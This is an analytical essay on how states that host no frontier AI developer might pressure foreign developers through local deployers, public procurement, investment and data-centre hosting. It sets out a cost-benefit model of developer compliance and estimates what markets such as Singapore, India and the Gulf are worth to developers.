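# How states without frontier AI developers can influence foreign ones through domestic deployers and public procurement

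## Why deployer states look for indirect influence

A handful of companies, nearly all based in the United States or China, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, each of which can write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions. Banks, hospitals, tax offices and employers in other countries use these models too. Governments in those countries have to deal with the consequences when a model fails, but they have almost no say in how it is built. Some now regulate or bargain with local customers, hoping these customers will put pressure on the foreign companies.

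A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. A *deployer* is a firm or public body that uses someone else's model in its own product or work. A *deployer state* has firms and agencies that use frontier models but hosts no frontier developer. A developer's *home government* is the government of the country where it is based. An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests and studies AI models, usually without the power to compel developers to do anything.

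### From the developer to the user

Suppose an American company trains a language model, which is the expensive step. *Global AI Governance—Part 1* (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, 2024) conservatively estimates that developing a model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, costs around 100 million dollars. The company then sells access to the model, directly or through a cloud platform that runs it in its own data centres. A software firm buys that access and builds a product for screening job applications. It may fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the firm's own examples, or leave the model unchanged and supply it with documents from a database at each query. An employer in a deployer state licenses the product, uses it to screen applicants, and rejects one of them.

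The deployer state has no control over the training run. Its parliament can pass a rule that covers foreign developers, and international law allows this, but Hacker and colleagues distinguish between prescribing a rule and enforcing it. A small state usually has no access to the people responsible for a breach or to the company's assets.

A state has a little more leverage over the cloud platform, which it can fine if the platform has a subsidiary or data centre in the country. The state can also require parts of the supply chain to be located within its borders. For example, the highest level of the EU's draft certification scheme for cloud services required local data storage and a global headquarters in the EU, although the scheme was voluntary and the sovereignty requirement has since been weakened. Such localisation rules determine where a model runs and who can read the data, but they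 do not change how the developer trained the model.

The software firm may be local or foreign, and its legal position can change. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes a "provider", the Act's word for a developer, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one significantly, or uses a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose such as recruitment. It then has heavier duties, and to meet them it may need information that only the original developer holds. A local rule can therefore lead a deployer to request information from a foreign company.

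The state can most easily enforce its rules against the employer, which has an address and a bank account in the country and, in some sectors, a licence it could lose. The applicant can also complain to an authority or sue, which gives the state a second means of enforcement at little cost.

An open-weight model breaks this chain near the top, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's service. The software firm may never sign a contract with the developer, in which case it has no contractual way to pass on the employer's complaint.

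### Developer states and deployer states

Hacker and colleagues extend the distinction between developers and deployers from companies to countries. They count perhaps two to four developer states, class most countries as deployers, and treat those whose firms heavily modify models as a grey area. The classification depends on the measure used. In 2024 they named Britain, France and the United Arab Emirates as hosts of a few powerful models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classes all three as deployers because, by published estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both fall below it.

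Chatham House, the London policy institute, considers it unrealistic for a deployer state to build its own frontier model. It thinks that no middle power can match American and Chinese spending and that most countries cannot achieve complete technological independence, though they could gain some control and leverage.

States can also regulate foreign developers directly, and outside the EU South Korea has gone furthest. Its AI Framework Act took full effect on 22 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, the law binds foreign companies that serve Korean users even if they have no physical presence in the country. A foreign company must appoint a local representative if it passes any of several thresholds, such as an average of one million Korean users in the last quarter of the year. Article 32 adds safety duties for systems that took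 at least 10²⁶ operations to train, use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) notes that no Korean model reaches that amount of computation and that only a few American ones probably do. In practice, therefore, Article 32 applied only to foreign developers when it took effect.

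But the largest administrative fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars, or one five-thousandth of the estimated cost of developing GPT-4. The science ministry can issue corrective and suspension orders, but the fine for disobeying one is capped at the same amount. The ministry has also announced a one-year grace period in which it will investigate only grave cases, such as loss of life.

A state without frontier AI developers issues no permit that a foreign developer needs before it trains a model. The state can still tax local sales and, as Korea does, require the developer to appoint a local representative. Schwab and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the common problem when they describe a state as having to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

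Developers' customers are easier to reach than the developers themselves, and Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer give several reasons in a second essay, *Global AI Governance—Part 2*. A state needs no foreign cooperation to penalise a local firm. Building an application on top of a model takes roughly the same skills as ordinary software development, so they expect many small and medium-sized deployers. Platform regulation, by contrast, has had to deal with a few giants that all prefer lenient enforcement. Deployers that follow the rules will want the regulator to catch competitors that don't. Deployers also have an interest in stricter rules for developers, because they would get safer products and could share liability with the developers.

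Indirect influence depends most on that last reason, because a firm that is liable for a model it did not build has a motive to make demands of the firm that did. But the argument assumes a competitive market of deployers, which Hacker and colleagues predicted but did not measure. They also accept that deployers cannot reduce some risks, and they are uncertain whether a state's efforts to gain negotiating power as a large buyer would succeed. To influence developers, they look instead to coalitions of deployer states in international standards bodies, where each national body usually has one vote.

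Not every deployer state chooses to put obligations on its deployers. Korea's ministry was worried about burdening all of industry. It interpreted the Framework Act so that deployers mostly fall outside it, and moved their duties to developers and distributors. In Park's example of recruitment software, the developer and the reseller must protect the hiring company, which counts as a "user", while the job applicant gets little protection. Park thinks this misplaces responsibility because sophisticated deployers often have substantial control over how a system operates.

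### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues have made the most detailed count so far of the AI rules written by states without a frontier developer. They covered the EU and nineteen other such jurisdictions, including Singapore, India, the UAE, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched statutes, regulations, official guidance, national strategies and pending bills, using only primary texts. They recorded every provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and breach monitoring, and serious incident reporting. If a completed search found no provision, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

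The search found 101 instruments with 382 positive provisions, and confirmed 205 absences. Only 85 of the provisions (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions. Britain has twelve, all in two statutes, one on online safety and the other on crime and policing. None of the twelve imposes a duty on the company that provides a general-purpose model.

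Schwab and colleagues conclude that where duties do apply, they fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms, which the responsible institutions mostly regulated already for other reasons. Similarly, 90 of the prohibitions address what someone does with a system, while 24 address what a system can do. But the conclusion oversimplifies the collection as a whole. In systemic risk assessment, 46 percent of the provisions give the task to a public authority, nearly as many give it to the model's provider, and only three provisions give it to deployers.

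These figures count sections of documents, so a long guideline adds more to them than a short statute does, regardless of legal force. The researchers did not measure compliance, and they excluded defence and national security. They chose the twenty jurisdictions partly for the languages the team could read, and they warn against generalising to other countries.

Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but their section on evaluation contradicts this. There they count two binding provisions that reach the company that built the model, one in the EU AI Act and the other Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act. The Korean text supports the abstract. The official English contents list gives Article 30 the heading "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" (Ministry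 of Science and ICT, 2026). When parliament passed the law, the ministry presented the article as a basis for government support of verification that the private sector runs for itself (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2024). Article 32, which has "obligation" in its heading, requires companies above the computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks and submit the results to the minister. Korea therefore requires frontier developers to assess risk, but Article 30 looks like a poor basis for saying that it also requires them to have their models evaluated.

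### Three routes, and what counts as influence

A deployer state that wants to affect a foreign developer through parties at home has three routes open to it.

- It can require domestic deployers to test, document or monitor the AI they use, so that they pass the requirement on to their supplier in a contract term known as a flow-down clause.
- It can attach purchasing conditions to government contracts, so that a developer or reseller has to meet them to win the business.
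- It can have a regulator that already supervises banks or hospitals act on what the national AI safety institute finds, since the institutes themselves have no enforcement powers.

Success on any of these routes could take different forms. In the mildest, the developer gives the customer test results, a risk assessment or a fuller account of its training data. The customer learns more about the model, but the model does not change. Schwab and colleagues relay the argument that most AI compliance will take this form, because a developer can supply more detailed documentation in one market than in another at little extra cost. Such compliance is *divisible*, meaning that the developer can offer it in one country without changing its model or conduct elsewhere.

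A change to the local product goes further. The developer or a downstream vendor adds a label to generated images, tightens a filter or switches off a feature for users in that country. Chile offers a small example. The national consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed. The change left shoppers better informed and did not require any developer to retrain a model.

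The most demanding kind of influence gets the developer to change the model itself or the decision to release it. The developer might retrain the model, build in a safeguard for all users, or delay or abandon a launch. Some hazards call for this. Schwab and colleagues point out that whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, and every product that runs on the model inherits the result. Employers and ministries can't fix such a model themselves, although they can refuse to buy it. This kind of influence is also the hardest to prove, because one would have to know what the developer would have released without the pressure. It is likely to be the largest concession for the developer too, since a change made for one country's customers alters the product for all the others.

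## How a developer weighs a demand from one country

A developer that receives a demand from a deployer state can meet it, refuse it or offer something cheaper. If the company cares only about profit, its choice depends on four quantities:

- V, the profit at stake in the affected part of the country's market
- p, the chance that the state carries out its threat if the developer refuses
- C, the cost of the cheapest way to satisfy the demand
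- P, the expected cost of other states asking for the same thing

A developer that complies keeps V and pays C + P. A developer that refuses loses V with probability p, so on average it keeps (1 − p) × V. Complying is better when V − C − P is greater than (1 − p) × V, which simplifies to:

p × V > C + P

V is less than what the country's customers pay, because serving them costs money. It also includes only the sales that the threat would stop. A rule for banks, for example, puts sales to banks at risk but not sales to students. If the developer is short of computing capacity, it can sell some of the capacity it withdraws from the country to customers elsewhere, which lowers V further.

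If the state threatens a fine, the fine replaces V. A company following this rule would not spend even 25,000 dollars on a report to avoid Korea's maximum fine of about 20,000 dollars. Any real pressure to obey the Korean law has to come from elsewhere, such as from customers who don't want a supplier that is openly breaking it.

### A cheap demand and an expensive one

A hypothetical developer expects 300 million dollars in profit from a country over three years, and it estimates a 50% chance that the government will shut it out if it refuses a demand. Refusing would therefore cost it 150 million dollars on average.

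The government asks for documentation that costs 5 million to prepare. Twenty other governments each have a one-in-four chance of following, and each that does would add 2 million, so P is 10 million. The total is 15 million, and the developer complies. It would comply even if it thought the government was almost certainly bluffing, because the break-even value of p is 15 divided by 300, or 5 percent.

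Now the government asks the developer to hold back a new model worldwide until local experts have tested it, which would cost $500 million in lost sales. The developer refuses, and would do so even if it were certain to lose the country, because the whole market there is worth only $300 million. If refusing carried a 50% chance of losing the country, V would have to exceed $1 billion for the developer to agree, not counting P.

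The developer can also offer the documentation rather than refuse outright. If the offer cuts the chance of a ban from a half to a tenth, the developer's expected cost is 45 million, much less than the 150 million expected from refusing. Of that, 15 million is for providing the documentation and dealing with other states that copy the demand, and 30 million is for the remaining risk of a ban. A state that asks for a delay may well get documentation instead.

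### Who loses more from a break

The developer has to guess p, and a sensible guess depends on what the government would lose by carrying out its threat. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that although trade benefits both sides, the side that would suffer less from a break gains power by being able to threaten one. His main case was Nazi Germany, which became the dominant customer of small countries such as Bulgaria while they remained minor suppliers to Germany.

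Most deployer states are in Bulgaria's position. Suppose a ban would cost the country's banks, hospitals and software firms $2 billion while they found a replacement for the model, and would cost the developer $300 million. The developer then has good reason to doubt that ministers would go through with the ban, and might put the probability at a tenth instead of a half. Its expected loss from refusing the demand falls to $30 million.

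That is still twice the cost of the documentation. The country's larger loss affects the developer's decision only through p, so a state with far more to lose than the developer can still get cheap concessions, though Hirschman's asymmetry makes expensive ones unlikely.

R. Harrison Wagner, in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), used bargaining theory to show that the less dependent party in an economic relationship does not automatically win political concessions. It wins them only if both parties do better by exchanging economic benefits for political concessions than by bargaining over the economic gains alone. A government with some hold over a developer could ask for lower prices, a local data centre or a safety commitment, but any leverage it uses to get one is unavailable for the others. Schwab and colleagues observe that much AI policy in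 deployer states aims at a fair share of the technology's benefits, through computing power, skills and support for local languages, and that many governments find this more pressing than reducing risk. Such governments might choose the data centre over the safety commitment.

A rival willing to comply can change the outcome. Suppose the government asks for a new safeguard, with C at 180 million, P at 20 million, V at 300 million and p at a half. The developer refuses, because refusing costs 150 million on average and complying costs 200 million. Then a competitor offers to build the safeguard. A ban would now hurt the country less because the government has a replacement, so p rises to nine-tenths. The competitor would also take the developer's customers and might keep them beyond the three years, so V rises to 400 million. Refusing now costs 360 million on average, so the developer builds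 the safeguard, though it still won't accept the 500-million-dollar delay.

If every competitor also refuses, a ban would leave the country without a frontier model. The developer might then put p at a tenth, and the government would get only its documentation. Each developer's answer depends on what it expects the others to do, and the first to give in makes refusal riskier for the rest.

An open-weight model can also serve as the replacement, which makes a ban more credible. But it too may lack the safeguard the government wanted.

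### Bradford's five conditions in a small market and a populous one

Even a developer that gives in may do so for one country only. Under the *Brussels effect*, one jurisdiction's rules spread abroad because firms find a single worldwide standard cheaper. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described how the EU exports its rules in this way in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford gives five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet:

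1. It has a consumer market so large that companies cannot avoid it.
2. It has built institutions with the capacity to regulate.
3. Its politicians want strict rules.
4. It regulates something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave.
5. Companies find it better to behave the same way everywhere than to take advantage of laxer rules in other markets.

Bradford thinks only the EU currently meets all five conditions. The United States has the market and the regulators, but in recent decades it has not wanted the strictest rules.

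A country the size of Singapore, with about six million people, fails the first condition because a developer can leave without much damage to its worldwide business. India has more than 1.4 billion people, about three times as many as the EU, and looks much harder to leave. But V measures profit, and users on free or very cheap plans may add little to it.

Bradford's second condition, regulatory capacity, favours Singapore over India. She ties capacity to GDP per head rather than total GDP, so she expects China to need a long time to match the EU. She argues that people who consume less worry less about protective rules. This explains the public's appetite for regulation better than it explains the skill of regulators, but either way it counts against India. Schwab and colleagues score countries out of ten on democracy and AI governance institutions, giving Singapore 6.62, India 4.64 and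 France 7.85. The score also includes a corruption index, so it is only a rough guide to what a regulator can do.

Neither country has a body that can test a model and then act on the results. Schwab and colleagues found eleven jurisdictions with a body mandated to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its models and ask it to restrict or recall them, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic*. Those powers should raise a developer's estimate of p in Europe. But M. V. Iradukunda, a researcher cited by Schwab and colleagues, considers the AI Office under-resourced for its mandate and thinks developers may lead the implementation of its rules.

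Political will is also scarce, at least for rules about models. Singapore and India both publish testing methods but leave it to others to apply them. India's November 2025 AI Governance Guidelines are a strategy document, although the country's February 2026 amendment to its rules for online intermediaries is binding law. Strict rules may take more political will now than when the EU wrote its data protection law. Anton Leicht, a critic of attempts to constrain frontier developers from abroad, argues that such regulation used to work because few people paid attention to it. On his account, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, the American government now treats control over its AI industry as a strategic imperative.

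Consumers meet the fourth condition in both countries, since few people would move abroad to use a chatbot. Business customers are more mobile. A multinational bank in Singapore, for example, could buy the model through its London office and do the work there. Indian ministries and domestic firms are less able to do this, so a populous country has some advantage on this condition too.

### What other governments copy

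Bradford also describes a legal version of the Brussels effect, in which governments adopt EU-style laws themselves. A developer has to account for such copying when it estimates P. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) considered both versions and thought it likely that companies would change products sold outside the EU in response to parts of the planned AI Act. They wrote before ChatGPT came out and before the Act had its current rules for general-purpose models.

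Governments have copied the Act less than its supporters hoped. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington policy institute CEPA, identifies Peru as the main imitator, with two AI laws modeled on the EU's, and reports similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. Analysts doubt that Peru can enforce its laws. Ben Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (2025) concludes that the Act's effect abroad fits Bradford's theory less well than "experimentalist" governance, in which jurisdictions try out different rules and learn from one another. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) similarly presents the European rules as a source of lessons for other governments, though it predicts that they will remain controversial.

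However, P is not zero. Schwab and colleagues found bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria that would require companies providing models to evaluate them, assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. None has become law. A developer that expects these bills to pass has more reason to resist the first small state that asks for an evaluation, because how it responds may set the terms for four more countries. But if all these countries asked for the same evaluation, the developer could do the work once and P would be small.

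### Whether a developer can comply in one country only

Bradford's fifth condition depends more on the demand than on the country that makes it. She gives several reasons why a company might keep to one standard. Some acts are legally indivisible, such as a merger, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Some services are technically hard to split, for example when engineers build privacy protections into a product's basic design. Separate versions can also lose economies of scale. Even a company that could easily separate its markets may choose not to, because customers elsewhere would resent getting less protection than Europeans.

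A developer has to compare the cost of a local version with the cost of a worldwide one. Suppose a filter for one country costs 20 million dollars to build, test and maintain, and a worldwide filter costs 60 million. If only one country demands a filter, the developer builds the local one. If four countries each want their own version, separate filters would cost 80 million, so a single worldwide filter is cheaper.

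Joel Christoph, who studies AI governance at Harvard, argues in *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (April 2026, summarised by Schwab and colleagues) that most AI compliance is divisible, meaning that a developer can comply in one market without making the same changes in others. To comply with the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that collect, process and store personal data, and then had no economic reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and change only the risk assessments and disclosures that come with it, giving European customers the full set and everyone else the minimum. Running two tiers costs little because the model, which is the expensive part, already exists.

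Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Rules may eventually require safeguards that change the model itself. If the EU specifies its requirements early enough, they could then shape the model that users everywhere get.

Iradukunda reaches a more optimistic conclusion in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (October 2025), which Schwab and colleagues also summarise. The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Iradukunda argues that its safety measures apply to the whole model, not just to a product built on it. Since customising a model for each market is also expensive, Iradukunda concludes that signatories will follow the Code everywhere, and that users in Kenya or India will get the same protection as users in Germany.

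Christoph and Iradukunda agree that a change to the model tends to reach every market, but Christoph thinks fewer of Europe's current demands require such a change. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) lists the Code's main requirements for models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations: a safety and security framework, evaluations before release, a report on each model, and reports of serious incidents. A developer could send all the resulting documents to Brussels and none to Singapore, which supports Christoph's view.

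The benefits of the tests behind the documents are harder to limit to one country. If an evaluation for the EU shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, every user gets the improved version, including users in Singapore, even if their government never sees the report.

The Code also covers security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Iradukunda is right about security, because a developer cannot protect a model from theft by securing it only in Europe. A thief who copies it from a data centre in Texas has the same model that Europeans use.

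But a developer can also limit misuse with a separate classifier, a smaller program that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It can switch a classifier on in one country and off in another, but few companies would want to explain why their model refuses to help with weapons in Europe and helps with them elsewhere. The concern for reputation that Bradford describes is therefore probably a stronger reason to keep such safeguards uniform than the cost of customisation.

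Iradukunda's argument also shows only that the Code sets a minimum standard for the developers that sign it. If a signatory already ran the same tests under its own safety policy, the Code changed little. And when a small state benefits from a safeguard made for Europe, that reflects the EU's influence rather than the small state's.

Small states can still benefit from work done for European regulators. Christoph's February article starts with a developer's compliance team choosing between a package for Europe alone and one that other regulators can accept. He proposes a standard summary of each evaluation that lists the model version, the testers' access, their methods and the hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge the result without repeating the test. Suppose adapting the European package for another country costs 200,000 dollars and P is negligible. A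 country with a V of only 10 million dollars and a 5 percent chance of carrying out its threat could get the adapted package, because p × V is 500,000 dollars, which exceeds the cost of adapting it.

Christoph expects this to work best in countries that import AI. Countries that want an AI industry of their own may prefer separate tests, even at higher cost, because the work trains local evaluators. He also warns that while official guidance remains vague, developers build packages based on their own interpretations of it, and these packages become expensive to unify later.

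The following table runs from the demands that are easiest to confine to one country to those that are hardest.

| Demand | What the developer can confine to one country | What reaches users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Data residency | Storage and processing in local data centres | Nothing |
| Documents | The report and its disclosures | Repairs that follow from tests done for the report |
| Content filters | Filters on requests and answers | Any behaviour the developer trains into the model |
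| Release timing | A later launch of a model it hosts itself | A delay only if it postpones the launch everywhere |
| Dangerous-capability safeguards | Classifiers and checks on customers | Refusals trained into the model, and protection against theft |

A developer can delay a model's release in one country without delaying it elsewhere. In the invented example, the developer earned about 100 million dollars a year from the country, so a six-month delay there would cost it at most about 50 million. It would accept that to avoid an expected loss of 150 million, but it would not accept a worldwide delay costing 500 million. The government would gain six months to examine the model, but its own firms would have to wait while competitors abroad used it. Even a market as large as the EU can face such delays. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025)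 reports that technology companies increasingly withhold new services from Europeans and blame EU law. A local delay achieves much less with an open-weight model, which people can usually download from abroad.

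## What Singapore, India and the Gulf are worth to frontier developers

A developer knows roughly how much profit it would lose without a given country's customers, but outsiders have to estimate this from a few published figures. The most useful figures come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, because it had to publish its accounts before listing on the stock market in November 2026.

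Nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from American customers, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic收入结构曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Reuters on the draft prospectus. The rest of the world therefore supplied about a third. Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 was $17.0 billion, twelve times the figure for the same months of 2025, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, estimates that sales had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October. If the American share has not changed, the rest of the world now pays Anthropic about $27 billion a year.

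Much of this money passes through cloud companies. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An Indian bank that buys Claude this way is also a customer of the cloud company, which has its own business in India to protect. A ban on the model would therefore cost the cloud company money as well as the developer.

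OpenAI is smaller by revenue. Sacra's *OpenAI* puts OpenAI's sales at $6.7 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and at an annual rate of $40 billion in July. Google's figures are harder to use because its parent company, Alphabet, divided its 2024 revenue into only the United States and three large regions. Asia-Pacific supplied 16 percent, but that region includes Japan and Australia, and most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so the figure is a poor guide to what Indians or Singaporeans pay for Google's AI models.

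A country's share of use gives a rough idea of its share of revenue. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, attributed about 22 percent of use to the United States in September 2025. Americans brought in about two-thirds of the revenue, and the other 78 percent of use brought in the remaining third. Each 1 percent of worldwide use was therefore worth about 0.43 percent of revenue outside the United States and about 3 percent inside it.

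These ratios could easily be wrong by a factor of two for any one country. The Index's country figures count conversations in Anthropic's own apps, but 79 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from metered use, much of it by business software that doesn't run through those apps.

### Singapore

The September 2025 Index found that Claude use in Singapore was about 4.6 times what the country's working-age population would predict. Singapore has about 0.08 percent of the world's working-age people, so it accounted for almost 0.4 percent of Claude use.

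At the average foreign rate, Singapore would bring Anthropic about $140 million a year, or 0.17 percent of its $80 billion in sales. At the American rate, it would bring in about $1 billion. Singapore is richer than most of Anthropic's foreign markets, so the actual figure is probably between the two. A share of 0.5 percent, for example, would be $400 million a year, or about $67 per resident, compared with about $157 in the United States.

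Singapore's role as a regional headquarters could make the official figure larger than the actual market, because multinational companies often sign contracts there for offices all over Asia. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, is an extreme case. In its 2025 financial year, it billed 18 percent of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2 percent of its sales there. A regulator in Singapore has little influence over business that is only billed there, because a customer can move the contract to Tokyo or Sydney and carry on as before.

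OpenAI chose Singapore as its Asia-Pacific hub in 2024. Having staff and a legal presence there makes it easier for Singapore's authorities to collect a fine or summon a manager. But the office adds little to the profit at stake, and a developer facing an expensive demand could move a sales office for far less than it would cost to change a model.

### India

India has far more users than Singapore, but most of them pay little or nothing. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* reports 100 million weekly users in early 2026 across free and paid plans, an eighth of the worldwide total of about 800 million. India would supply the same share of ChatGPT's revenue only if its users paid as much on average as users elsewhere.

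OpenAI's prices suggest that it earns little from each Indian user. In August 2025 it introduced ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan, in India at 399 rupees a month, about a fifth of the Indian price of its standard paid plan. In November it began giving new subscribers a free year of Go. If 5 percent of Indian users eventually paid the full 399 rupees a month (a little over $4), their subscriptions would bring in about $250 million a year, or 0.6 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the July rate.

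Business customers also bring in revenue. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that India is among the top five countries by number of users of the company's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The ranking is based on users rather than spending, so it doesn't show how much revenue they bring in.

Anthropic has fewer Indian users but charges them more. 中财网's *Claude印度推出卢比定价 Anthropic本地化扩大第二大市场* (2026), a Chinese report on Claude's new rupee prices, describes India as Claude's largest market outside the United States, with 5.8 percent of worldwide use. An annual Claude Pro subscription costs about $21 a month in India and $17 in the United States. The Indian price includes tax, which explains most of the gap. Before tax, Indians pay roughly what Americans do, despite much lower incomes.

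At the average foreign rate, India's 5.8 percent of use would be worth 2.5 percent of Anthropic's revenue, or $2 billion a year. This is probably too high, since the average includes richer countries such as Germany and Japan. If Indian use earned half as much, it would be worth about 1.2 percent of revenue, or $1 billion. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, describes the 5.8 percent as a share of Anthropic's "customer base", which makes it sound closer to a share of sales than it is.

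India's large outsourcing companies complicate the estimate. Anthropic has partnerships with Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, whose engineers write software for clients worldwide. If an American client pays for the engineers' Claude accounts, the revenue is American even though the accounts are used in India. If the Indian company pays, a ban would put that revenue at risk, but it would also handicap one of India's most important export industries, so a developer would have good reason to doubt that India would impose it.

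Indian demand has already changed how Anthropic offers Claude. Customers can now run it on servers in India through Amazon's cloud. Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* links this option to regulated industries with sensitive data. Anthropic cited strong demand from Indian businesses for local hosting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is now built for India* (2026). The change cost little because Amazon already had the data centres, and it did not alter the model.

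### The Gulf

The Gulf states have small populations, but their governments can spend heavily and direct many of the region's largest companies. Abu Dhabi, the richest of the United Arab Emirates, announced a digital strategy in January 2025 with a budget of 13 billion dirhams over three years. That is about $1.2 billion a year, which has to cover cloud computing, automation and staff training as well as AI models. A contract for a tenth of the budget would be worth about $120 million a year, or 0.15 percent of Anthropic's current sales.

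A subscription for every public employee would add little to a frontier developer's sales. One million seats at $20 a month, the annual-billing price of Claude's standard team plan, would cost $240 million a year, or 0.3 percent of Anthropic's sales. Heavier users would pay more. About 250 customers each pay Anthropic over $10 million a year. To supply $400 million a year, a Gulf state would need forty customers at that threshold, about a sixth of the current number worldwide.

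A single Gulf state is probably closer to Singapore than to India in market size, but its spending is unusually easy to withdraw. A few officials can tell the ministries, the national oil company and the state-owned bank to change supplier, whereas the Indian government would have to persuade or compel thousands of private firms. A developer should therefore consider a Gulf state more likely than India to carry out a threat to switch, even though the developer would lose less business.

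### Gulf investment and data centres

Investing in developers gives Gulf governments a second source of influence. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and the Qatar Investment Authority took part in a $13 billion round the previous September. Singapore's GIC, which manages the country's foreign reserves, was one of the February round's two lead investors (GIC, 2026), and Temasek, another of Singapore's state-owned investors, took a smaller part.

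A regulator can threaten a developer's recurring sales, while an investor can withhold only money it has not yet handed over, so the developer loses no more than the cost of replacing that money. Suppose a fund withholds $5 billion because a developer refuses a safety commitment. If other investors will provide the same sum at a valuation 2 percent lower, the developer's refusal costs its existing shareholders about $100 million, and that cost falls close to zero when many investors want to buy.

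The shares a state already owns in Anthropic give it little control over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can appoint and remove a majority of the directors. A state fund that tried to force an expensive change would also reduce the value of its own shares. Likewise, if Singapore banned Claude, it would hurt an investment held for the public.

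In a memo to staff that *Wired* reported in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf funds some soft power over the company and make later requests harder to refuse. He wanted to take the money without agreeing to anything else. Anthropic now depends less on any one investor because it can sell shares to the public, and it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. But it has also signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, so it may need outside capital again.

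A country that hosts data centres can also withhold computing capacity. In May 2025 OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster of data centres whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. A developer short of capacity could lose a great deal if the host delayed the power supply or raised the price. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that this capacity cost significantly more than comparable capacity under long contracts.

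The UAE's leverage comes from hosting data centres and depends little on Emirati customers. The data centres can serve users in other countries, so the government could restrict ChatGPT at home and still rent out the buildings. Carrying out a threat to close them would also hurt the UAE, leaving it with expensive equipment and no tenant. The American government also has a say, since the most advanced chips need an export licence to reach the Gulf.

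The publicly known conditions of Gulf AI deals mostly bind the Gulf side. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement assuring the American and Emirati governments that the technology would be used securely and responsibly. G42 had already promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In principle, a Gulf state could ask for safety testing in return for capital or electricity, but it would have to give up something else to get it. So far, these governments have mainly bargained for chips and data centres.

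### What a share of the market can pay for

Applying the decision rule to these markets requires converting revenue into profit, and the result depends on which margin is used. By the ordinary accounting measure, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which would make every customer worthless in this calculation. Sacra gives an adjusted margin of 15 percent, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash donations.

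Even 15 percent is probably too low for this purpose, because it deducts research and training costs that Anthropic would still have to pay after leaving a country. Deducting only computing costs from revenue leaves 42 percent. Those costs still include computing used for training, but they exclude sales staff and the commissions that cloud companies charge. The table applies both margins to sales of $80 billion a year. In the last column, the developer expects a one-in-ten chance of losing three years of profit, the same probability used earlier for a state that would suffer badly from its own ban.

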